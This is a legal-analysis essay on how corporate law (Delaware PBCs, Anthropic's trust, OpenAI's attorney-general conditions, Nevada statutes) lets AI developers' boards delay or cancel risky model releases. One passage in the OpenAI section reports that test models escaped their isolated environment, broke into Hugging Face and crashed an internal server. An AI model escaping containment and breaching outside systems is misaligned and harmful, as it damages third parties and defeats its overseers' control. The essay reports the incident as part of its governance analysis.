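Under section 365(b), a director who makes an informed and disinterested decision about the balance satisfies the duties owed to the company and its shareholders, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" the decision. This works much like the business judgment rule, but a shareholder of an ordinary corporation can rebut that rule's presumption by showing that the directors deliberately served someone else's interests. The same showing is not evidence of a breach by PBC directors, because they are supposed to serve other people's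 interests too.

Under section 365(c), a failure to strike the balance by directors with no conflict of interest does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of exculpation and indemnity, unless the charter provides otherwise. An exculpation clause therefore covers these directors, and the company may still pay their legal costs. Owning shares in the company is not in itself a conflict, so a director with a large shareholding can vote to release a profitable model and keep the protection.

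Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because the company's conduct affects them or its charter names them as beneficiaries. Section 367 requires the plaintiffs to hold at least 2% of the shares between them or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At a value of $1.5 trillion, 2% of Anthropic would be worth $30 billion, so the $2 million alternative lets thousands of investors sue who otherwise couldn't.

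At least every two years, the board must also send shareholders a report on how well the company has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress. The company need not publish the report or have an outsider certify it unless its charter or bylaws require that.

A new company becomes a PBC through its first charter, and an existing company does so by amending its charter. When the Delaware General Assembly created PBCs in 2013, an existing company needed the approval of 90% of its shares to become one and two-thirds to stop being one. The legislature cut the 90% to two-thirds in 2015. In 2020 it abolished both two-thirds requirements, along with objecting shareholders' right to make the company buy their shares at a price set by a judge. Now a company can adopt or drop the form if its board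 proposes the change and a majority of the voting shares approves it. A widely held PBC whose shareholders tire of its mission can therefore drop the form as easily as it can make other major charter changes, if the board agrees.

### Drakes Landing

For thirteen years, no Delaware judge explained in a written decision what duties PBC directors owe. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook did so on July 29, 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, a dispute over a company that lends to international students.

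The company, MPower Financing, had loans that required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by January 31, 2025, and it had failed to raise the money by selling shares, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Delaware Court of Chancery Addresses Whether Revlon Applies to PBCs*. Two existing lenders, Tilden Park and King Street, offered $20 million. In return, the debt MPower owed them would convert into shares, raising their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. One of the lenders had chosen two of MPower's directors, so the board gave the decision to a committee of independent directors. The committee hired its own lawyers and financial advisers, looked for other offers and approved the deal. Other shareholders, whose stakes shrank drastically, sued the committee members for breach of duty and the lenders for aiding the breach.

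Neither side disputed that a deal like this would have triggered the *Revlon* duty to seek the best price in an ordinary corporation. Cook held that the duty does not apply to a PBC. Directors who had to pursue the highest price above all else could not also balance the three interests in section 365(a).

According to Greco and Guarnera's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026), the claims then failed because the shareholders had conceded that the committee members were independent and disinterested, and had argued only that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better offer. That argument concerned the shareholders' money, not how the committee had weighed it against the other two interests, so they had not overcome section 365(b). Cook read the phrase about ordinary, sound judgment as a bar on waste. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery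 Examines Fiduciary Duties* (2026) reports that he dismissed the complaint with prejudice, so the plaintiffs can't rewrite it and try again.

Cook left open whether courts should review the sale of a PBC under a modified form of enhanced scrutiny, in which they would consider whether the directors' balancing of interests fell outside a reasonable range. He suggested that MPower's committee would have passed that test, according to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. They are partners at Wilson Sonsini, which also worked on Anthropic's listing. Cook also thought the claims would almost certainly have failed under the new safe harbours in section 144, but he did not need to decide that.

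The ruling comes from a trial court, and MPower was an easy case in one respect, because the financing that kept the company alive was good for both its students and its business. Nobody has yet asked a Delaware judge to approve a PBC board's choice to make shareholders much poorer for the benefit of strangers. The plain words of Section 365(b) cover that choice, but a judge reviewing a $60 billion loss may look harder at whether the directors were properly informed.

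For an AI developer, the ruling matters most if the company is for sale. Unlike directors of an ordinary corporation, PBC directors can now take a lower cash bid from a buyer who promises not to release a dangerous model. If a later court adopts the modified scrutiny, however, they will have to justify how much money they turned down. Greco and Guarnera advise boards to record in their minutes how they considered each of the three interests. Wachtell Lipton (2026), another law firm, warns that the PBC form "is not a free pass" and that directors need a clear record.

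### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has been a PBC since 2021. Its first charter committed it to developing AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", according to Willison (2026), a software developer who read the old filings. Later versions replaced that phrase with the long-term benefit of humanity, and Anthropic kept this wording in its registration statement. A board can cite the commitment to responsible development to justify either cancelling a model or releasing it.

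Anthropic decided early on that the PBC form was not enough. It explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the form lets directors consider the public but doesn't make them answerable to it. Its solution was the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes as a "purpose trust". The trustees manage it to achieve an aim, whereas most trusts exist to benefit particular people. At first the trustees chose one of five directors. They now have the right to choose four of seven, though one of those seats needs additional approval.

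Four of the five trustee seats are filled. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

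Directors chosen by the trust have not always held a majority on the board. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others. The charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties, so the trust's directors could not outvote the others.

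Anthropic added the founders' power when it went public. It now has five classes of shares:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together at most 49.9% | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the directors the trust doesn't choose | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
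| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders left in it for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no end date. After the Class F share disappears, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will make it harder to replace the board quickly.

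This protects a cautious board from investors more thoroughly than anything in the PBC statute does, but not from the founders, two of whom, including the chief executive, are directors.

### Enforcing the trust agreement

If trustees fail to do their job, for instance by leaving a board seat empty for years, a shareholder who wants a court to enforce the trust agreement against them must meet much stricter requirements than those in section 367. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports that an investor or group must have at least 10% of the votes carried by "Non-Trust Voting Shares", hold them continuously for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. The 10% calculation excludes the founders' Class F share and any shares the trustees own.

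If all of Anthropic's shares carried votes, 10% of a $1.5 trillion company would be worth $150 billion. The actual figure is lower because Class N shares have no votes, but it is still far more than most investors can afford. Anyone who first bought shares at the listing can't qualify before November 2027. The trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company have their own rights to enforce the agreement, so in practice only the trustees and the people they are supposed to check can hold the trustees to it.

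The hurdle applies only to the trust agreement, so investors keep their other remedies.

### Who decides on a release

The test case assumes that the board cancels the model, but at Anthropic managers would normally decide. Before each release, the company's Frontier Red Team examines whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks. The company may then delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. A board committee on safety and risk helps oversee this process. The committee's members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

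Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing severe risks, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessments and the resulting release plans are adequate. But Sharma points out that both the board and the trust must approve the risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

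Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. That is true of the exception, but the registration statement gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). The trustees influence releases mostly by choosing directors and giving advice.

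Delaware law gives the board final authority over a company's business, so Anthropic's directors could overrule the chief executive's decisions in either direction or dismiss him. But in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus requiring management to leave such decisions to the board.

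Section 365(b) protects directors, but its text does not mention officers. A Responsible Scaling Officer who is not a director would have to rely on the ordinary defences, and exculpation does not cover officers in derivative suits. The board therefore has good reason to vote on any cancellation that would cost billions.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made a decision of this kind in April 2026. Its model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Instead of putting it on general sale, Anthropic gave access to a limited group of companies and other organisations so they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools.

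Any Delaware board could have done the same. A developer whose model helped criminals break into hospitals and banks would face lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of the large customers it depends on. Giving those customers early access may also have been good business. The facts fit version A, so the PBC form added little. Anthropic was still private, and a shareholder who objected to how the board struck the balance would have needed 2% of the shares to sue.

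The decision is good evidence that Anthropic will forgo some sales for a time, but weaker evidence of what it would do if caution meant a large and permanent loss. Mowshowitz (2026), a critic who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the registration statement plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand. A company with bills of that size can afford to delay its best product more easily than to cancel it. Sharma suggests that boards ask the chief financial officer to model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch, to find out whether the delay would itself cause a financial crisis.

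### Changing the charter or leaving Delaware

These arrangements depend on Anthropic's charter, which can be amended. Under Delaware's default rules, the board must propose an amendment and a majority of the votes must approve it. The founders' 50.1% is enough to win the shareholder vote, but the trust's directors could block the proposal if all four seats were filled. Delaware also gives a class of shares its own vote on any amendment that would damage its special rights. As the only holder of Class T, the trust could veto an amendment that abolished its board seats.

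That separate vote does not cover mergers unless the charter extends it to them. A board could merge the company into a new one with a different charter, and a class without its own veto could lose its rights. By default, converting the company into a Nevada or Texas corporation needs only board approval and a majority of the votes, so a class could lose its rights that way too. The main safeguard is the board itself, which is one reason an empty trust seat matters.

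Anthropic's charters have gone beyond the defaults. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that, under an earlier charter, changing the trust's provisions required the votes of at least 75% of the board and a large majority of shareholders. Under the version in force in early October 2026, Class T could be converted into ordinary shares only with the consent of the trust and large majorities of several classes, according to loops. Stokel-Walker reports that changes to the structure that accompanied the listing need substantial agreement among several parties. Reuters reports that even if somebody not bound by the mission obtained the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions.

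Mowshowitz reads the new terms as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the trust agreement became public, raised the concern that investors could overrule it. If Mowshowitz is right, the structure resists pressure from investors to release a model, but not from founders and employees acting together. Employees also own shares, so they would lose money if a model were cancelled.

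### The test case in a Delaware PBC

Suppose now that the $500 billion developer is a PBC with a purpose like Anthropic's, again with ten directors and an exculpation clause. After the fall, the pension fund's shares are worth $880 million, so the fund easily meets the $2 million requirement.

In version A, the fund loses, as it would if the company were an ordinary corporation, because the directors acted for the company. They can add that they also considered the public.

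In version B the result changes, because the minutes record the trade-off that the statute requires the directors to weigh. On the figures used earlier, a 3% chance of an accident causing $10 trillion of damage, cancellation costs the shareholders an expected $45 billion, after allowing for the chance that the accident would wipe them out, and spares everyone else an expected $285 billion of damage. This calculation would be evidence of bad faith in an ordinary corporation, but in a PBC it is the best evidence that the directors did their job.

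The fund could still argue that the directors forgot about the shareholders. Minutes that mentioned only the public would support that argument, since a board that never considered the $60 billion could hardly claim to have made an informed balance. Even then, section 365(c) prevents the fund from treating the failure as bad faith. Exculpation would cover the directors, so the fund would first have to demand that the board sue, and the suit should end there. This conclusion rests on the text of the statute and one ruling about a financing, but it leaves the directors much safer than they would be in an ordinary corporation.

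In version C, the two directors with stakes in the rival developer lose both protections, because section 365(b) requires a disinterested decision and section 365(c) applies only to directors without a conflict of interest. The other eight keep theirs, since the statute applies to each director separately. If the two hid their stakes and pushed the others to cancel, the fund could sue them for disloyalty, even if the public had benefited.

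The PBC form does not help directors keep their seats. Investors in a widely held PBC could still elect a new board, which could release the model and propose dropping PBC status. At Anthropic, only the trust and the founders could replace the directors.

### Permission without obligation

Critics correctly object that the statute allows a PBC's directors to be cautious but doesn't require it. Suppose the same ten directors saw the same evidence of a 3% risk and released the model because they valued its benefits to users or thought that a less careful rival would soon release something similar. Section 365(b) would protect them just as fully, because their decision would be informed and disinterested, and some people of sound judgment would approve it. The people harmed by an accident could not sue over how the directors had balanced the competing interests, and the shareholders who could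 sue would have made money from the release.

Defenders of the form can accept most of this and reply that permission is valuable in itself. A PBC board that stops a release for the public's sake can give its real reason, so staff and regulators can learn that reason later. After *Drakes Landing*, a board can also refuse a bidder for being reckless.

A stronger legal duty would also have drawbacks. If shareholders or the public could win a case by proving that directors had balanced profit and public benefit wrongly, judges would have to decide how dangerous a model was and how much profit its safety was worth. They could be too cautious or not cautious enough, and they could order a release as well as forbid one. Laster's answer to McRitchie, that regulation should deal with harm to outsiders, applies here too, although it helps little where that regulation doesn't exist.

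Shareholders' right to enforce the balance is unlikely to deter a reckless release. In a listed PBC, a diversified pension fund that feared an accident would damage the rest of its portfolio could easily own the $2 million of shares it needs to sue, but it would face the same protections that defeat the fund in version B.

Anthropic's own approach is to have the trust choose careful directors. That may work better than lawsuits, because trustees can act before a release and don't have to prove that anyone broke the law. But it depends heavily on who the trustees are. Frazier called selecting five people for this role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the founders had helped to choose the first ones. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The current trustees' careers, in global health, national security,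 economics and physics, partly support his view, though people from those fields may resist management better than specialists who share its outlook.

The rule on rivals' risks comes closest to an obligation. An AI developer that wants to release a dangerous model will usually argue that others are about to do the same, and at Anthropic, trustees who are not supposed to profit from the release must approve that argument. But the rule is in a company policy, which the board can amend without a shareholder vote.

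## OpenAI: safety decisions under conditions set by two attorneys general

The four OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 had more legal freedom to put safety first than the board of any ordinary Delaware corporation, but within five days three of them had agreed to give up their seats.

Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, whose directors choose their own successors. In 2019 the directors moved its business into a for-profit company so that Microsoft could invest. Microsoft later held 49% of that company and committed up to $13 billion, but the nonprofit's directors still controlled the company. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, conclude that the directors were apparently obligated only to the nonprofit's mission of building safe AI that benefits humanity. OpenAI had warned investors to think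 of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

Microsoft learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. Over the following weekend, investors and senior managers pressed the board to take Altman back. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it couldn't be their duty to let the company die. One director answered that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

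On November 19 the directors appointed a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, and Microsoft offered Altman and his colleagues jobs in a new research team. The offer made the staff's threat to leave believable because they now had somewhere to go together. Even Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors, signed the employees' letter. The board still had all its legal powers when it gave in, but the company was about to lose its researchers.

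Fried and Reiter, relying on press reports, think that worries about safety played at least some part in the chief executive's dismissal. Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety. The two explanations overlap in practice, because a board that can't rely on its chief executive's information can't judge safety either. The directors had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened.

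### Why the attorneys general had a say

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a PBC in which the nonprofit would hold a large stake but no control. Such a change requires more than the agreement of the charity's board and investors, because a nonprofit has no shareholders to protect its purpose and state attorneys general do so instead. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

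California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also claimed authority over OpenAI, although it is not a California corporation. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), his agreement with OpenAI, relies on a state law that covers nonprofits from other states if they do business or hold assets in California. Delaware was therefore not the only state with a say, despite the internal affairs doctrine.

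After talks with the offices of both attorneys general, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. It completed the restructuring on October 28. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion, in the new public benefit corporation. Microsoft held 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%.

### What the conditions require

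Under paragraph 8 of the California agreement, the PBC's charter must require its board "to consider only the Mission" on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". The directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" on these issues. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, benefits all of humanity.

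OpenAI put this rule in Article III of its charter and added that no director or officer has "any liability whatsoever" for complying with it. That clause protects officers, whom the PBC statute's own protection does not cover.

The rule has an untested legal weakness, because a charter can't normally override the PBC statute's duty to balance three interests. OpenAI's drafters dealt with this by writing that the board must consider only the mission "having considered the appropriate balance" of the three. In effect, the charter settles the balance in advance for every safety decision, and no Delaware judge has yet decided whether that is allowed.

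The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to make a model safer, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A separate contract must give the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the PBC but can attend all its board and committee meetings. The board resolution of September 15, 2024, which defines the committee's authority in full, is not public.

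The Foundation has "the sole power and authority" to appoint the PBC's directors through a special class of shares, Class N. It can also remove them. Under the charter, other shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months if holders of two-thirds of their votes agree, but the Foundation then chooses the replacements.

Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, allowed the two boards to overlap almost completely. At first Kolter was the only Foundation director without a seat on the PBC's board. The conditions required a second such director within a year. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He attends the PBC's board meetings without a vote.

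| | Delaware's PBC statute | OpenAI's conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What directors weigh in a safety decision | Shareholders' money, the people affected and the public benefit | The mission alone |
| Who else can stop a release | Nobody | The Foundation's safety committee |
| Who can enforce the rules | Shareholders with enough shares | Two attorneys general, acting through the Foundation, as well as shareholders |
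| How the company can change its mission | A board proposal and a majority of the votes | The Foundation must also approve, after 21 days' notice to the attorneys general |
| Reports on the public benefit | To shareholders, at least every two years | To the public, at least every year |

All of this depends on what counts as "safety and security". Fried and Reiter expect the phrase to cover many decisions, because most AI projects raise some safety question. OpenAI has not published an interpretation. On other matters, such as lobbying, the directors go back to balancing competing interests. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from Not For Private Gain, a campaign by a former employee and advocacy groups, calls that limit regrettable but the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal.

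### Changing the company's form or state

The California agreement does not bar OpenAI from reincorporating outside Delaware. But the PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or alter its charter in a way that particularly harms the Class N shares, including through a merger. Converting into a Texas or Nevada corporation would replace the Delaware charter, so it would need that approval if the new charter weakened the mission or the Class N rights.

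The Foundation must also give Bonta's office 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. A conversion that copied the old charter closely might not trigger this notice. Delaware secured a separate promise of advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which would probably cover such a conversion.

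Moving would not free OpenAI from the California agreement, which ends only if both parties consent in writing. The more serious gap is that the Foundation's board can give up the Class N shares, and with them its power to appoint directors. This would presumably count as a change of control, but the agreement entitles the attorney general only to notice of such a change, not a veto. To stop it, his office would have to persuade a judge that the Foundation's directors were betraying the mission.

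### Who can enforce the conditions

A member of the public who fears a dangerous model can't sue over any of this. Latsonas (2026) explains in *The Punctilio of Humanity* that donors and intended beneficiaries generally have no right to enforce a charity's purpose. Enforcement therefore falls mainly to attorneys general.

Bonta's office can sue in San Francisco Superior Court over a breach of the agreement. Both attorneys general can also act if the Foundation's directors breach their duties as charity directors. Neither official needs to own shares, ask the board to sue first or show that the company lost money, as a shareholder in a derivative suit usually must. The California agreement also differs from a derivative suit in that it binds the Foundation, so a court would order the Foundation to use its powers over the PBC.

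Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could also use these powers to intervene if the safety committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Delaware's PBC statute gives nobody outside the company a comparable right. An attorney general would still have to prove the case, and a judge would probably give the Foundation's directors some latitude in judging how dangerous a particular model was.

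Enforcement also depends on what the two offices know. The California agreement entitles Bonta's staff to meet senior PBC managers every quarter and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year. Both offices have many other duties, and voters may replace either attorney general with someone less interested in AI.

### The safety committee in practice

Under OpenAI's published framework for severe risks, an internal staff group assesses each model, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether it is safe to release. The committee can overrule that decision. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

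Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said that nobody had resisted. He did not give the reasons for the delays or their length, so his testimony is evidence that the committee uses its power, but not that it would cancel a very profitable model.

A more serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but decided they did not need to stop testing. They resumed the tests on July 7, three days after the models had crashed an internal server. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about these warnings.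 Its remit covers model development as well as release, so it could have stepped in.

OpenAI has assigned the committee to oversee the investigation. The committee's members are part-time directors, and as of September 2026 there was no public sign that the Foundation had hired any staff to help them.

The members' loyalties may matter more than their time. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that directors who sit on both boards may find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation also has a direct interest, because it will receive more shares if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain says this could bias the Foundation towards speed.

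### What the Musk verdict settled

Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018, brought the most prominent private challenge to the company's move away from its nonprofit origins. He sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit commitment and that its leaders had breached their duties. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that a federal jury ruled against him on May 18, 2026.

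The trial did not decide what "safety and security" covers, whether the charter can settle the balance in advance or whether the Foundation is doing its job. Those questions belong to the attorneys general, who were not the plaintiffs and whose agreements remain in force. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That is an odd description of the nonprofit, because its committee can halt a release.

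### The test case with OpenAI's charter

Suppose now that the $500 billion developer has OpenAI's charter, ten directors and a foundation with the same powers and a 26% stake.

Version A's minutes are now a problem because they record that release would bring lawsuits and lose customers, and the charter forbids the directors to consider shareholders' money in a safety decision. The clause that removes liability covers only directors who obey that rule. The pension fund would still lose, because it can hardly complain that the board thought about its money, and the ordinary protections of a PBC remain. But if the directors released a model and recorded the revenue as a reason, an attorney general could use the minutes as evidence against them.

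The charter requires Version B. The fund's best argument would be that a charter can't replace the statute's balancing test. Even if a judge agreed, the directors would have the same protection as those of any other PBC, as long as they had also considered the shareholders. A careful board might therefore record both the financial cost and its decision to give that cost no weight.

If the safety committee itself halts the model, the fund has to sue the foundation as a controlling shareholder. Fried and Reiter note that controllers of Delaware companies can owe duties when they block a board's decision, but they doubt that these duties would restrain OpenAI's Foundation, since the charter puts the mission first. The fund would also struggle to find a selfish motive, because the foundation owns 26% of the shares and would lose $15.6 billion of the $60 billion fall.

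In version C, a director who votes to help a rival has considered a forbidden interest, so the clause does not protect the two directors with stakes in the other developer. But if neither sits on the safety committee, the committee can examine the model and halt it for its own reasons, and the cancellation would stand regardless of what the two directors did.

Investors would find it hard to replace the board. They could remove at most three of the ten directors in a year. Based on OpenAI's October 2025 shareholdings, Microsoft would have about 36% of the shares outside the foundation, enough to block any removal if votes are proportional to shares. Staff could still threaten to leave, as they did in 2023.

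### Whether guardians do more harm than good

Fried and Reiter call directors like those of OpenAI's Foundation "self-appointed mission guardians". Investors supply the money but can't replace them, and nobody can measure whether they are serving humanity well. Critics usually expect such guardians to give way to investors, but Fried and Reiter argue that the guardians may also do too much and harm both the investors and the mission.

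Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to a board on which nine of the eleven members chose their own successors and protected the company's social mission. In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of its Israeli manufacturer, because it did not want its ice cream sold in the occupied territories. Several American states sold their Unilever investments, and lawsuits followed. Unilever then gave the manufacturer the rights to keep selling in the territories permanently.

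Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, when the directors nearly destroyed the investors' stake and still failed to remove Altman. Sutskever and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, later founded competing companies. Fried and Reiter prefer the arrangement Anthropic had before its listing, under which a large majority of investors could amend the trust and so remove its trustees.

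Two companies are a small sample, and one of them went two decades without an open conflict. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes. OpenAI's investors had accepted in writing that they might lose everything for the sake of the mission, and two years after the board tried to remove Altman, the company was worth about $500 billion. The harm to the mission is harder to dismiss, but Altman would also have remained chief executive if the board had done nothing. The failed attempt's added harm was the loss of the directors and, perhaps, some of the researchers.

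The episode also suggests that the guardians were too weak, since employees and a rich partner could defeat them in five days. Delaying one model is a much smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive, so staff are less likely to revolt when a committee does it. Giving investors a way to remove the guardians would protect investors, but Fried and Reiter admit that it would also make the guardians less able to protect the public. In a footnote they say they don't know whether OpenAI's arrangement is good for society.

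The next pressure on the arrangement may come from the stock market. Fried told Gioino that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to sell its shares at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement.

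## Nevada and the early xAI

While Elon Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit commitments, his AI company, xAI, was a Nevada corporation. Nevada gives directors of an ordinary corporation more freedom than Delaware does to give weight to the public's interests. It also makes directors pay damages only for deliberate wrongdoing, a limit that equally protects those who release a dangerous model too soon.

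### What the statute lets directors weigh

Most of the relevant law is in one section of the Nevada Revised Statutes, NRS 78.138. Subsection 1 requires directors and officers to use their powers in good faith and "with a view to the interests of the ...". It does not equate those interests with the shareholders'. Subsection 3 adds the business judgment presumption.

Subsection 4 is a constituency statute, a law that lets directors weigh the interests of people other than shareholders. A Nevada board may consider employees, suppliers, creditors, customers, the economy of the state or nation, "the interests of the community or of society" and, last on the list, shareholders. The board may also give weight to the interests of any particular person or group, and under subsection 5 it need not treat the effect on any one group as the dominant factor.

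It is less clear whether a board may knowingly make the company poorer. Subsection 4 covers directors acting with a view to the corporation's interests, so a shareholder could argue that they may help the public only where doing so also helps the company, much as in Delaware. The directors could answer that the legislature listed society alongside shareholders and let the board weigh them, which would be pointless if society mattered only when shareholders gained. The directors have the better reading, but no Nevada court appears to have applied it to a board that admitted giving up a large profit to benefit the public.

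Subsection 6 prevents anyone from using these permissions as grounds for a lawsuit. For example, a town harmed by a company can't sue the directors for failing to consider the town's interests.

### Damages only for deliberate wrongdoing

Under subsection 7, a shareholder who wants damages from a director must rebut the business judgment presumption and then prove a breach of duty that involved "intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law". Unlike a Delaware exculpation clause, this limit on damages applies automatically unless the company's articles provide for greater liability, and it has no separate exception for disloyalty.

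Unlike Delaware, Nevada also protects officers in derivative suits, so a head of safety who held back a model would have the same defence as the board, even without being a director.

Nevada made the protection automatic in 2001. Michael Bonner, a lawyer, told legislators that he had seen thousands of Nevada corporations since 1987 and could remember only one without a clause providing it, a small business that had used an office-supply form. He wanted small firms without lawyers to have the protection too.

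In *Chur* (2020), Nevada's insurance commissioner sued the directors of an insurer for gross negligence. The Nevada Supreme Court held that under subsection 7, directors are liable only if they knew that their conduct was wrong, so even gross negligence is not enough. In 2025 the court let the commissioner amend the complaint to allege that the directors had knowingly broken insurance regulations. By the same reasoning, directors of an AI developer who knowingly skipped a test required by state regulations could lose their protection.

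### What is left for an injunction

Subsection 7 limits damages only. A shareholder who asks a judge to stop or reverse a decision does not have to prove intentional misconduct, but the business judgment presumption still applies.

It is unclear how a plaintiff seeking an injunction could overcome that presumption. Before 2021, Nevada courts sometimes made directors with a personal interest in a deal prove that it was fair. The state's Supreme Court has since rejected that approach in suits for damages, but it has not clearly decided whether a judge may still use it when the plaintiff seeks an injunction. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher's memorandum *Nevada Adopts Significant Corporate Law Amendments* (2025), Nevada's legislature has expressly rejected Delaware's entire fairness review, which suggests that a judge may not.

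Another section, NRS 78.650, lets holders of a tenth of a company's shares ask a court for an injunction and a receiver to run the company if its directors have grossly mismanaged it. In the test case, a tenth of the developer's shares would cost $44 billion after the fall in their price. A judge would also have to be willing to take control from the directors for being too careful.

Nevada judges have issued orders to protect shareholders' votes. In a 2019 case between an investment fund and Liberated Syndication, a judge barred the company from using its shareholder list to seek votes unless it shared the list with the fund.

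### *Guzman v. Johnson*

The leading case on conflicts of interest is the Nevada Supreme Court's *Guzman v. Johnson* (2021). AMC Networks, a television company, had lent $65 million to RLJ Entertainment and acquired the right to become its majority shareholder. In 2018 it offered to buy the remaining shares for $4.25 each. A committee of two RLJ directors with no business ties to AMC negotiated the price up to $6.25, but could not look for other buyers because AMC refused to consider any. RLJ's chairman, Robert Johnson, had arranged a job and a stake in the merged company for himself.

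Lisa Guzman, a shareholder, sued the directors and AMC. Citing a 1958 Nevada precedent, she argued that the directors had to prove the merger was fair because of their personal interests. The court held that subsection 7 had displaced that precedent. A personal interest can help rebut the presumption, but the burden of proof stays with the plaintiff, who must also show deliberate wrongdoing. Guzman had only speculated that the two committee members feared losing their seats, which they had agreed to give up in the merger.

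Justice Kristina Pickering agreed about most of the directors but would have let the claims against AMC and Johnson proceed. She pointed out that the statute did not mention controlling shareholders and that the committee had rejected its own lawyers' advice to require a separate vote of minority shareholders.

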